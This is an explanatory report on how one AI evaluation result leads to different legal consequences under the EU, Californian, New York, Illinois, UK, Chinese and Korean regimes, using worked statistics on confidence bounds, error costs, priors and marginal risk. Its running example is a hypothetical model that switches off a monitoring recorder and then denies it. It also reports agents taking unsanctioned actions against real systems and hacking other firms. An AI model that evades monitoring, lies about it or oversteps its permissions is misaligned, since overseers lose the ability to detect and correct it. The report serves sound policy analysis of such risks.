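# Why the same AI model evaluation result can mean different things under different regulatory regimes

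## What an evaluation result is, and which regimes make use of it

An AI model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Its result is how a named version of the model performed under a stated protocol, which is the full specification of the test, including the tasks, tools, number of trials and grading. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes and outside firms test some of them again. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that attach duties to such tests, and the consequences of a result depend on whose rules apply.

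Suppose a developer designs a test to tempt a new model into hiding something. The developer gives the model a routine job on a computer where a separate program records its actions. In 3 of 50 trials, the model turns off the recorder and later denies having touched it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers of advanced AI to report "critical safety incidents", which can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But the Act counts such deception only when it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The 3 trials therefore don't count as an incident in New York, and the public would learn of them, if at all, from a summary of the developer's risk assessments.

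In the European Union, the same 3 trials in 50, which nobody in this example disputes, have a different legal role. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), requires developers of the most capable models to "perform model evaluation", and the accompanying Code of Practice names loss of control among the risks. The trials are then part of the evidence the developer must use to judge whether the model's risk is acceptable.

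### Four kinds of test

A capability test measures whether a model can do a given task. It is usually called a dangerous-capability evaluation when the task could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two common forms. In one, the model answers open-ended questions and a second model grades the answers against rubrics that domain experts wrote. In the other, testers give the model software tools and let it work through a task as an autonomous agent. Many of these agent tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a flag hidden in a target computer system.

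Success on such a task is strong evidence of capability, provided the testers did not tune the model on the same tasks beforehand. Failure is weaker evidence, because better prompts, better tools or further training might have produced a success. Evaluators call the use of such methods elicitation, and the institute conceded that it was far from being able to claim it could draw out as much as a well-motivated attacker could. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not imply a low score in another.

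Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. For questions of misuse, this comes closest to what a regulator would like to know, because the study includes its own baseline, without which a score is hard to interpret. The tasks are a weakness, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and have to use harmless stand-ins. Someone then has to argue that skill at the stand-in carries over to the real task. The studies are also slow, and the institute does not consider it practical to run one for every capability of concern.

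Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop people from using a model's harmful capabilities. Testers examine them mostly by red-teaming, which means trying to make them fail. Success reveals a weakness, but failure shows only that these testers found none with the time and access they had. How much a weakness helps an attacker depends on the capability it exposes, so a safeguard test is difficult to interpret without a capability test of the same model. A capability test is also difficult to interpret without a safeguard test, because a model that refuses every harmful request may score high once testers have bypassed its refusals.

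In behaviour tests, like the one with the recorder, testers set up a situation and watch what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. They learn that a behaviour can occur and how often it occurs in that situation. The rate may be quite different in ordinary use, because the situation is artificial and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Testers also find misbehaviour when they are not looking for it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, mention that the UK institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests.

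### The regimes

These tests have legal effect only through a regime, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that decide what a result leads to in one jurisdiction. Eight regimes matter most for advanced models. As of December 2026, they range from binding law with an active enforcer to arrangements that a company can leave when it likes.

The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state and also covers foreign companies that offer their models there. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and can now evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers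 that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter contains most of the detail on evaluation. The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the new powers. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was studying replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other firms, and that formal probes could open within the month.

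California's SB 53 was the first state statute to deal specifically with the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, bill analysis, 2025).

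New York's RAISE Act is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), a copy of the code verified on November 10, still lists January 1, 2027 as the starting date. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the attorney general will bring the cases. Both are preparing, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a dedicated enforcement unit and an open register for developers. Hochul has also established a state research center to examine, among other things, whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility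 and Research* (2026).

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's act, but its heaviest duties, a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit, start only in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's emergency management agency receives the reports, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

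All three state laws require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets the capability levels they consider concerning. None of the laws prescribes a list of tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That seems a fair reason, but it means two developers can test for the same danger in different ways, get results that nobody can compare, and both comply.

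Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary for developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, describes an executive order from that month that created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government also has binding powers under other areas of law. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

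The UK's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 as a government research body, not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, and its findings are not binding. Many governments have copied this approach. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with institutes or similar organisations that test models.

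China's Interim Measures for generative AI services are binding and have applied since August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads their enforcement. The measures cover services open to the public in mainland China, and a provider whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A national standard specifies the tests, which largely use question banks to check whether a model refuses the questions it should and still answers the others.

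South Korea's AI Basic Act, also binding, took effect on January 22, 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers it, promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Operators of the largest systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, but the act leaves the choice of tests largely open.

Elsewhere, binding rules on testing are rare. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they collected were legally binding, and almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

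### From test to consequence

Five steps lie between a test and anything a government does about it. For the model that switched off its recorder, they run like this:

1. Observation: in 3 of 50 trials, under this protocol, the model disabled the recorder and denied it.
2. Claim about capability: the model is able to disable monitoring of this sort, and sometimes does so without instructions.
3. Claim about risk: in real use, this would make some serious harm more likely, by some amount.
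4. Legal determination: the developer or an authority decides that the risk is acceptable or unacceptable, or that the event does or does not fall under a rule.
5. Consequence: anything from a line in a public document to an order that takes the model off the market.

Only the observation is a measurement. Every later step needs an assumption, a value judgement or a legal definition from outside the measurement, and regimes can differ at any of the five steps.

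Regulatory regimes can differ before a result exists, because they call for different tests. A provider that follows the Chinese standard will have findings about prohibited content, which the New York act does not require. The EU covers the risk of large-scale manipulation, which the American state laws do not, according to CSIS's comparison. Even when two regimes cover the same risk, they may not specify how to test for it. El Filali and Bedar observe that regulators treat evaluation as indispensable but do not say what it should consist of. The AI Act, for example, refers to "standardised protocols and tools" but gives little guidance on what those are.

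The claim about capability depends on how much testing is enough. The AI Security Institute tests in tiers, starting with light automated tests that take a few days and whose accuracy it rates as low. If these raise a concern, it follows with heavier testing that includes manual elicitation and some red-teaming, and in serious cases several weeks of expert work. The institute says it is an open scientific question how far light tests can substitute for heavier ones, and that light tests may miss what heavier ones would catch. Two authorities could therefore have the same reassuring score from a light test and disagree on whether it supports any claim about what the model cannot do.

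Inferring risk from capability requires describing a path to harm: who would use the model, for what, and what could stop them. For the recorder, it matters whether the deployed model could reach anything dangerous and whether a second monitor would notice. El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment, which sets out in advance which harms matter and what is tolerable, from evaluation, which tests by experiment whether the failures actually happen. Regimes describe the path to harm differently, and sometimes the law itself changes which paths count. New York's act excludes from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere. A model could therefore get full marks on a capability test by explaining a known attack technique without adding to its catastrophic risk as New York defines it.

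The legal determination depends largely on who makes it. Under the state laws, the developer first judges its own model against thresholds it chose. Developers in the EU also make the first assessment, but the Commission can run its own evaluation and reach a different conclusion. The determination also depends on the wording of the law. For example, New York's law has an exception for deception inside a test, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act reaches in the cases of the hacking agents.

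The regimes differ most in what they can do about a result. The UK institute can tell the developer and ministers what it found, but can do no more. CAISI is in much the same position, though other parts of the US government are not. The Commission can act against the model itself and keep it off the European market. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The act gives the attorney general no grounds to sue a developer over an alarming result if the developer discloses it truthfully and then follows its framework.

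## How one measurement can justify opposite decisions

Two regulators can accept the same test result, interpret it correctly and still make opposite decisions about the model. Their decisions also depend on who has to prove what, how bad each possible error would be, what they believed before the test, how widely people will use the model, and what they compare the model with.

### Who has to prove what

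Suppose a model attempts an attack task 50 times and never succeeds, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Its true success rate may still be above zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 trials more often than not. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean run became too unlikely, usually less than 5%. The chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

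p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5.8%. The lower bound is zero, as it is for any sample with no harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a practical weakness of the method.

Suppose two regulators both set the limit at a 5% success rate. The first can block a model only on proof that its rate is above 5%. A run with no successes doesn't prove this, so the model passes. The second can release a model only on proof that its rate is below 5%. The same run doesn't prove this either, because it is still compatible with a rate of 5.5%, so the model does not pass. The regulators agree on the limit, the confidence level and the data, and differ only in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

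With 50 trials, it takes at least 6 successes to prove that the rate is above 5%, and even zero successes can't prove that it is below 5%. Any result from 0 to 5 successes is therefore inconclusive. It leads to release if refusal requires proof that the rate is above 5%, and to refusal if release requires proof that it is below 5%. The model that switched off its recorder in 3 of 50 trials falls in this range. By the same method, its true rate could be as low as 1.7% or as high as about 15%.

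With 59 clean trials, the upper bound would fall to just under 5%, low enough to satisfy the regulator who wants proof of safety. A 1% limit takes 299 clean trials and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures. The number needed is roughly three divided by the limit. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

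These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which is often untrue of real test sets. If the 50 prompts were five families of ten similar prompts, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within families would make them equivalent to only about 26 independent prompts, by a standard correction that Kaur describes. The confidence level is also a choice, separate from the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of automated systems, distinguishes confidence, which deals with statistical uncertainty, from the limit, which expresses how much risk is tolerable. At 90% confidence, the upper bound for 0 of 50 falls to 4.5%, and the model passes under both burdens of proof.

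Developers have faced the same choice with real models. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but OpenAI applied those safeguards anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company released it under stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out the level of biological uplift that called for them. If the companies had required proof of danger, the same evidence would have justified weaker safeguards.

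*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes to make this burden a legal one, requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that its risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. That seems right for irreversible harms, but it would also delay harmless models until they had been tested enough. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

### What each error costs

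A regulator can make two kinds of error: blocking a model that would have done no serious harm, or releasing one that does. Call the costs C_block and C_harm, and let p now be the probability that release leads to serious harm. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × C_harm. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because the block is a mistake only if the model was harmless. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost should block when

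p × C_harm > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

If a regulator considers wrongly releasing a model 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, it should block the model when the probability of serious harm is above 1/100, or 1%. If another regulator considers it four times as bad, its cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. If both put the probability at 5%, then by their own values the first should block the model and the second should release it.

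The rule is much older than AI regulation. Doctors know it as the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which a treatment's expected benefit exceeds its harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer. In law, Kaplan used the same algebra to explain why criminal courts demand more proof than civil ones, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment, even though it is probably legitimate, because the bank would lose far more by approving a fraud than by annoying a customer.

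Regulators can have good reasons to weigh an unsafe release against a needless delay differently. A cyberattack would do more harm in a country whose hospitals run on old software, while a country whose firms depend on the model would lose more by going without it. This weighting also determines how much testing is enough. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks the model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. This regulator needs 915 trials with no harmful output before releasing the model. By the same formula, a regulator with a ratio of four needs only 276. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, would be enough for the second regulator but not the first.

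One weakness of the rule is that it considers each decision alone. The MIT notes make this point about verdicts, where the effect of repeated decisions on the whole system also matters. A regulator with a 20% cut-off could release ten models, each with a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes serious harm is about 40%.

### Earlier beliefs and the number of users

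People already have some idea of how likely a model is to be dangerous before they see a test result. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones, and it flags a new model. One regulator has seen little sign of danger in similar models, and before the test had put the probability that this one was dangerous at 2%. Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 safe ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 16 out of 114, or 14%.

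Before the test, another regulator had put the probability of danger at 30%, perhaps because an earlier version of the model had failed a similar test. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 240 of them along with 70 of the 700 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 77% chance of being dangerous (240 out of 310). Even if both regulators use the 20% cut-off, this one takes the flagged model off the market and the first leaves it on. Both gave the test the same weight, because the flag multiplied the odds of danger by eight in each calculation.

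Priors are likely to differ because the relevant information is scattered. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. More testing can narrow a disagreement over priors, but it cannot settle one over costs. If a second test with the same error rates and independent errors also flagged the model, the more optimistic regulator would raise its estimate to 57% and block the model too.

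Exposure, or how much a system is used, matters even when regulators agree on everything about the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) breaks down the expected loss from one use of an AI system into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and the severity of that harm. The expected national total is this loss multiplied by the number of uses. If one session in a million ends in harm, a country with 100 million sessions a year should expect 100 harmful ones a year, while a country with 500,000 should expect one every two years.

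This works best for accidents, such as bad health advice, which probably increase with the number of users, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm, and the victims may live in a country where hardly anyone uses the model.

### Compared with what

Absolute risk is the total risk, while added or "marginal" risk is the difference from some baseline. Suppose that, without AI, a country has a 4% chance of a crippling cyberattack in the next year. With the models already available, the chance is 20%. If a new model is also released, it rises to 21%.

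A regulator who applies the 20% cut-off to absolute risk will block the new model, even though blocking it would only bring the risk back down to 20%. A regulator who applies the same cut-off to the risk added by the release will allow the model, because the release adds 1 percentage point. If the baseline is a world without AI, the added risk is 17 percentage points, but blocking this model would remove only one of them.

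The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds is that a decision about one model should depend on what that decision can change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues on this basis that a model anyone can download adds little risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. The paper also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, because people can later retrain the model and remove its protections.

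If ten releases each add one percentage point to the chance of an attack and regulators compare each only with the last, all ten pass and the chance rises from 20% to 30%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Three developers with equally capable models could also each argue, correctly, that their own model adds almost no risk when the other two are available. Added risk therefore seems the better measure for an authority that can act on only one model, and absolute risk for one that can set rules for all of them.

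It is often unclear which baseline a developer means. GovAI's list of options includes human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI. Some risks may have no baseline at all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates most risks first without language models and then with them, but notes that loss of control over AI has no such baseline.

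### Disagreement and plain error

Not every reading of a result is defensible, however. The most common mistake is probably to treat failure to find a capability as proof that the model lacks it. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, a regulator may release or block the model, depending on the burden of proof, but neither decision shows that the model cannot do the task. As Kaur explains, a model that can do the task but rarely does would usually score 0 of 50 too. Before medical reviewers accept that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

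Dismissing clean results altogether is also a mistake. In Kaur's calculations, 520 clean prompts shift the odds in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by a factor of almost 14, which is substantial evidence. But between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

Another error is to confuse the probability that a safe model is flagged with the probability that a flagged model is safe. The test in the Bayes example flags 10% of safe models. For the regulator who started at 2%, a flagged model was 14% likely to be dangerous, not the 90% this error would suggest.

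Readers can also mistake what a percentage counts. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

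### When nobody can supply the numbers

An obvious objection to risk thresholds is that the probabilities of severe AI harms are largely guesswork. Koessler and colleagues, who favour such thresholds, concede much of this. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare and extreme events. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical settings. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of catastrophic AI risk, adds that an AI system might subvert its own assessment, a difficulty that older industries don't have.

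The usual reply is that a regulator who refuses to state a cut-off still has one. *How do physicians decide to treat* makes this point for medicine, where there must be some probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Similarly, a regulator who allows a model's release despite a 5% chance of serious harm is treating a wrongful release as at most 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers without an explicit risk tolerance still define one through their choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

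I think the reply is right about cut-offs but does less for the probabilities.

Suppose experts can only put the chance of serious harm between 0.1% and 10%. A regulator with a 20% cut-off can still allow the model's release, because the whole range is below the cut-off. A regulator with a 1% cut-off can't decide by the cut-off alone, because the range extends to both sides of it. That regulator has to fall back on a default, which means deciding again who has to prove what.

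As a compromise for now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators and companies use risk estimates to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. They would then base most decisions on whether a model has those capabilities, which is easier to test.

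## Legal thresholds: which models, which harms and how much risk

No major AI law sets a maximum probability of serious harm. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds for things that are easier to count, such as the computing power used to develop a model, the number of people one incident could injure, or the share of test questions a model may get wrong. A test result can have consequences under such a law only if the law covers both the model and the harm. If it does, the consequences also depend on how much of that harm the law allows.

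### Which models the law covers

Most legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model has to evaluate it. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same figure, as does the enforcement decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act, though it applies the figure to AI systems rather than models.

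Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and compute is only a proxy for them. Evaluators can judge these capabilities with indicators and benchmarks. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The EU AI Act's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

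A test result can therefore help bring a model under the EU Act, but not under California's SB 53, because that law gives no official the power to designate a model below the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only legislators can change them.

Duties under the American state laws also depend on the developer's size. In California, anyone who develops a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The table applies these rules to four imaginary models with the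 same evaluation finding, that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

| Training compute and developer's revenue | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion | Developer must assess the risk and judge whether it is acceptable | Developer must follow its framework and publish a summary of the result |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million | Same as above | No duty to publish the result, but no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
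| 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion | Same as above | No duties for this model |
| 8 × 10^24 operations, $2 billion | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model | No duties for this model |

The finding is equally alarming in every row, but in the last row it has no legal consequence under these laws. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below its threshold.

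China's rules for services that can sway public opinion apply regardless of how much computing was used to train the model, so a public chatbot far below the EU and California thresholds can still need a safety assessment in China. The tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025. It developed from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee. The 2024 document required companies that built a service on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities.

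The other regimes may still apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

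The main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do. A trained model can also do better by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a capability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it runs. The second model would be below every threshold in the table. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model they already have. Ansari concludes that compute is useful for a first screening but isn't enough on its own.

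That seems right, and it favours the EU's approach, in which the Commission can respond to a surprising test result. But the Commission may not develop this part of the law soon. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

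### Which harms the law counts

Under the EU's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no casualty figure.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies this definition by listing four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also draw up a longer list of possible risks, drawn from a wide range that includes risks to privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and animal welfare, and determine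 which are systemic for their model.

California's "catastrophic risk" is much narrower. A single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. (The California Legislature's bill analysis shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", but serious injuries count too.) The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
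- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues, who found that "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU regime. Gomez and colleagues also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. A hundred linked attacks that each cause $50 million in damage would total $5 billion, but they would count in California only if they were a single incident.

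Suppose that in a trial, 12% of volunteers change how they plan to vote in a referendum after discussing it with a model instructed to promote a false claim, compared with 2% of those who read a leaflet making the same claim. In the EU, this result bears directly on harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, which includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. The developer must consider the result when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable.

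In California, the same finding has almost no legal role. Manipulation is not one of the three routes to catastrophic risk, and a changed vote is neither an injury nor damage to property. A developer could legally leave the trial out of its published summary. The nearest exception is fraud, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "theft by false pretense". The model's persuasiveness would be legally relevant if the model, acting without human oversight, could trick people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident.

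China's standard would treat the trial differently again, because its tests check a model's answers for 31 listed risks, one of which is "false and harmful information". The false claim could therefore count against the model even if it persuaded nobody, while a persuasive but truthful answer would not fall under this heading.

For cyberattacks, the type of test matters as well as the result. In an uplift study, novices break into a test network in 30% of attempts with a model's help and in 5% without it. The EU's definition of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is what such a study measures. In California, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, that excludes an attack directed by a novice, however much damage it does. The result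 would be relevant in California if the model broke into the network alone and a real attack of this kind could do enough damage.

California's condition about human oversight does not apply to weapons of mass destruction, where expert-level help is enough. An uplift study on biology can therefore be direct evidence of catastrophic risk under California law, while one on hacking mostly isn't. This difference is odd, because the $1 billion threshold already excludes small attacks, and an attack on a hospital network is just as harmful when a human directs it.

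California's definition also sets a baseline. Like New York's act, it excludes risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere. In California, another general-purpose AI model does not count as such a source. A developer can cite a textbook that already contains what its model revealed, but not a rival's chatbot that reveals the same thing. The baseline for this kind of risk is therefore a world without such models, even though many are already in use.

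In China, TC260's 2024 document called on providers to focus on risks such as malware and biological weapons, and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, but it set no pass rate for any of these. This passage appeared in a chapter of general provisions, and the 2025 standard has no such chapter. A provider could meet every numerical requirement without learning whether its model can break into a network.

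### How much risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code describes how a developer should decide whether a risk is acceptable. The developer first defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although they can also include its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria, but not for the four specified risks.

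For cyber offence, a developer might define tiers by how often a model breaks into a simulated company network. Tier 1 could start at a success rate of 5%, tier 2 at 20% and tier 3 at 50%. A model that succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%, would be in tier 1. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

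A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The developer must describe which safeguards each tier requires, how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps those risks acceptable. The Code gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

The developer must then add a safety margin. The observed rate is 6%, but with only 50 attempts the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The margin must also allow for the possibility that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance, that the model will improve after the test, or that attackers will get around its safeguards. If the developer starts from 15% and adds 5 percentage points for weak elicitation, it gets 20% and has to treat the model as tier 2. Another developer could justify a smaller allowance and keep the same model in tier 1, because the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

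Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. A test score can therefore stop a release, but under criteria that the developer wrote. The AI Office does not have to agree with the developer's reasoning, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

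California requires much less. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it applies safeguards and how it reviews them and its assessments before releasing a model. The law does not require a safety margin or bar the release of a model whose risk is unacceptable. According to the California Legislature's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

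In California, the legal meaning of a score depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with a success rate above 20%, a developer that releases one scoring 25% breaks the law. The same release is probably legal if the framework only requires the developer to "consider" more safeguards above 20%. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

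Even clear promises may be hard to enforce. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

China's approach is the most mechanical. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks on the list, which range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and copyright infringement. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed pass marks:

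| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

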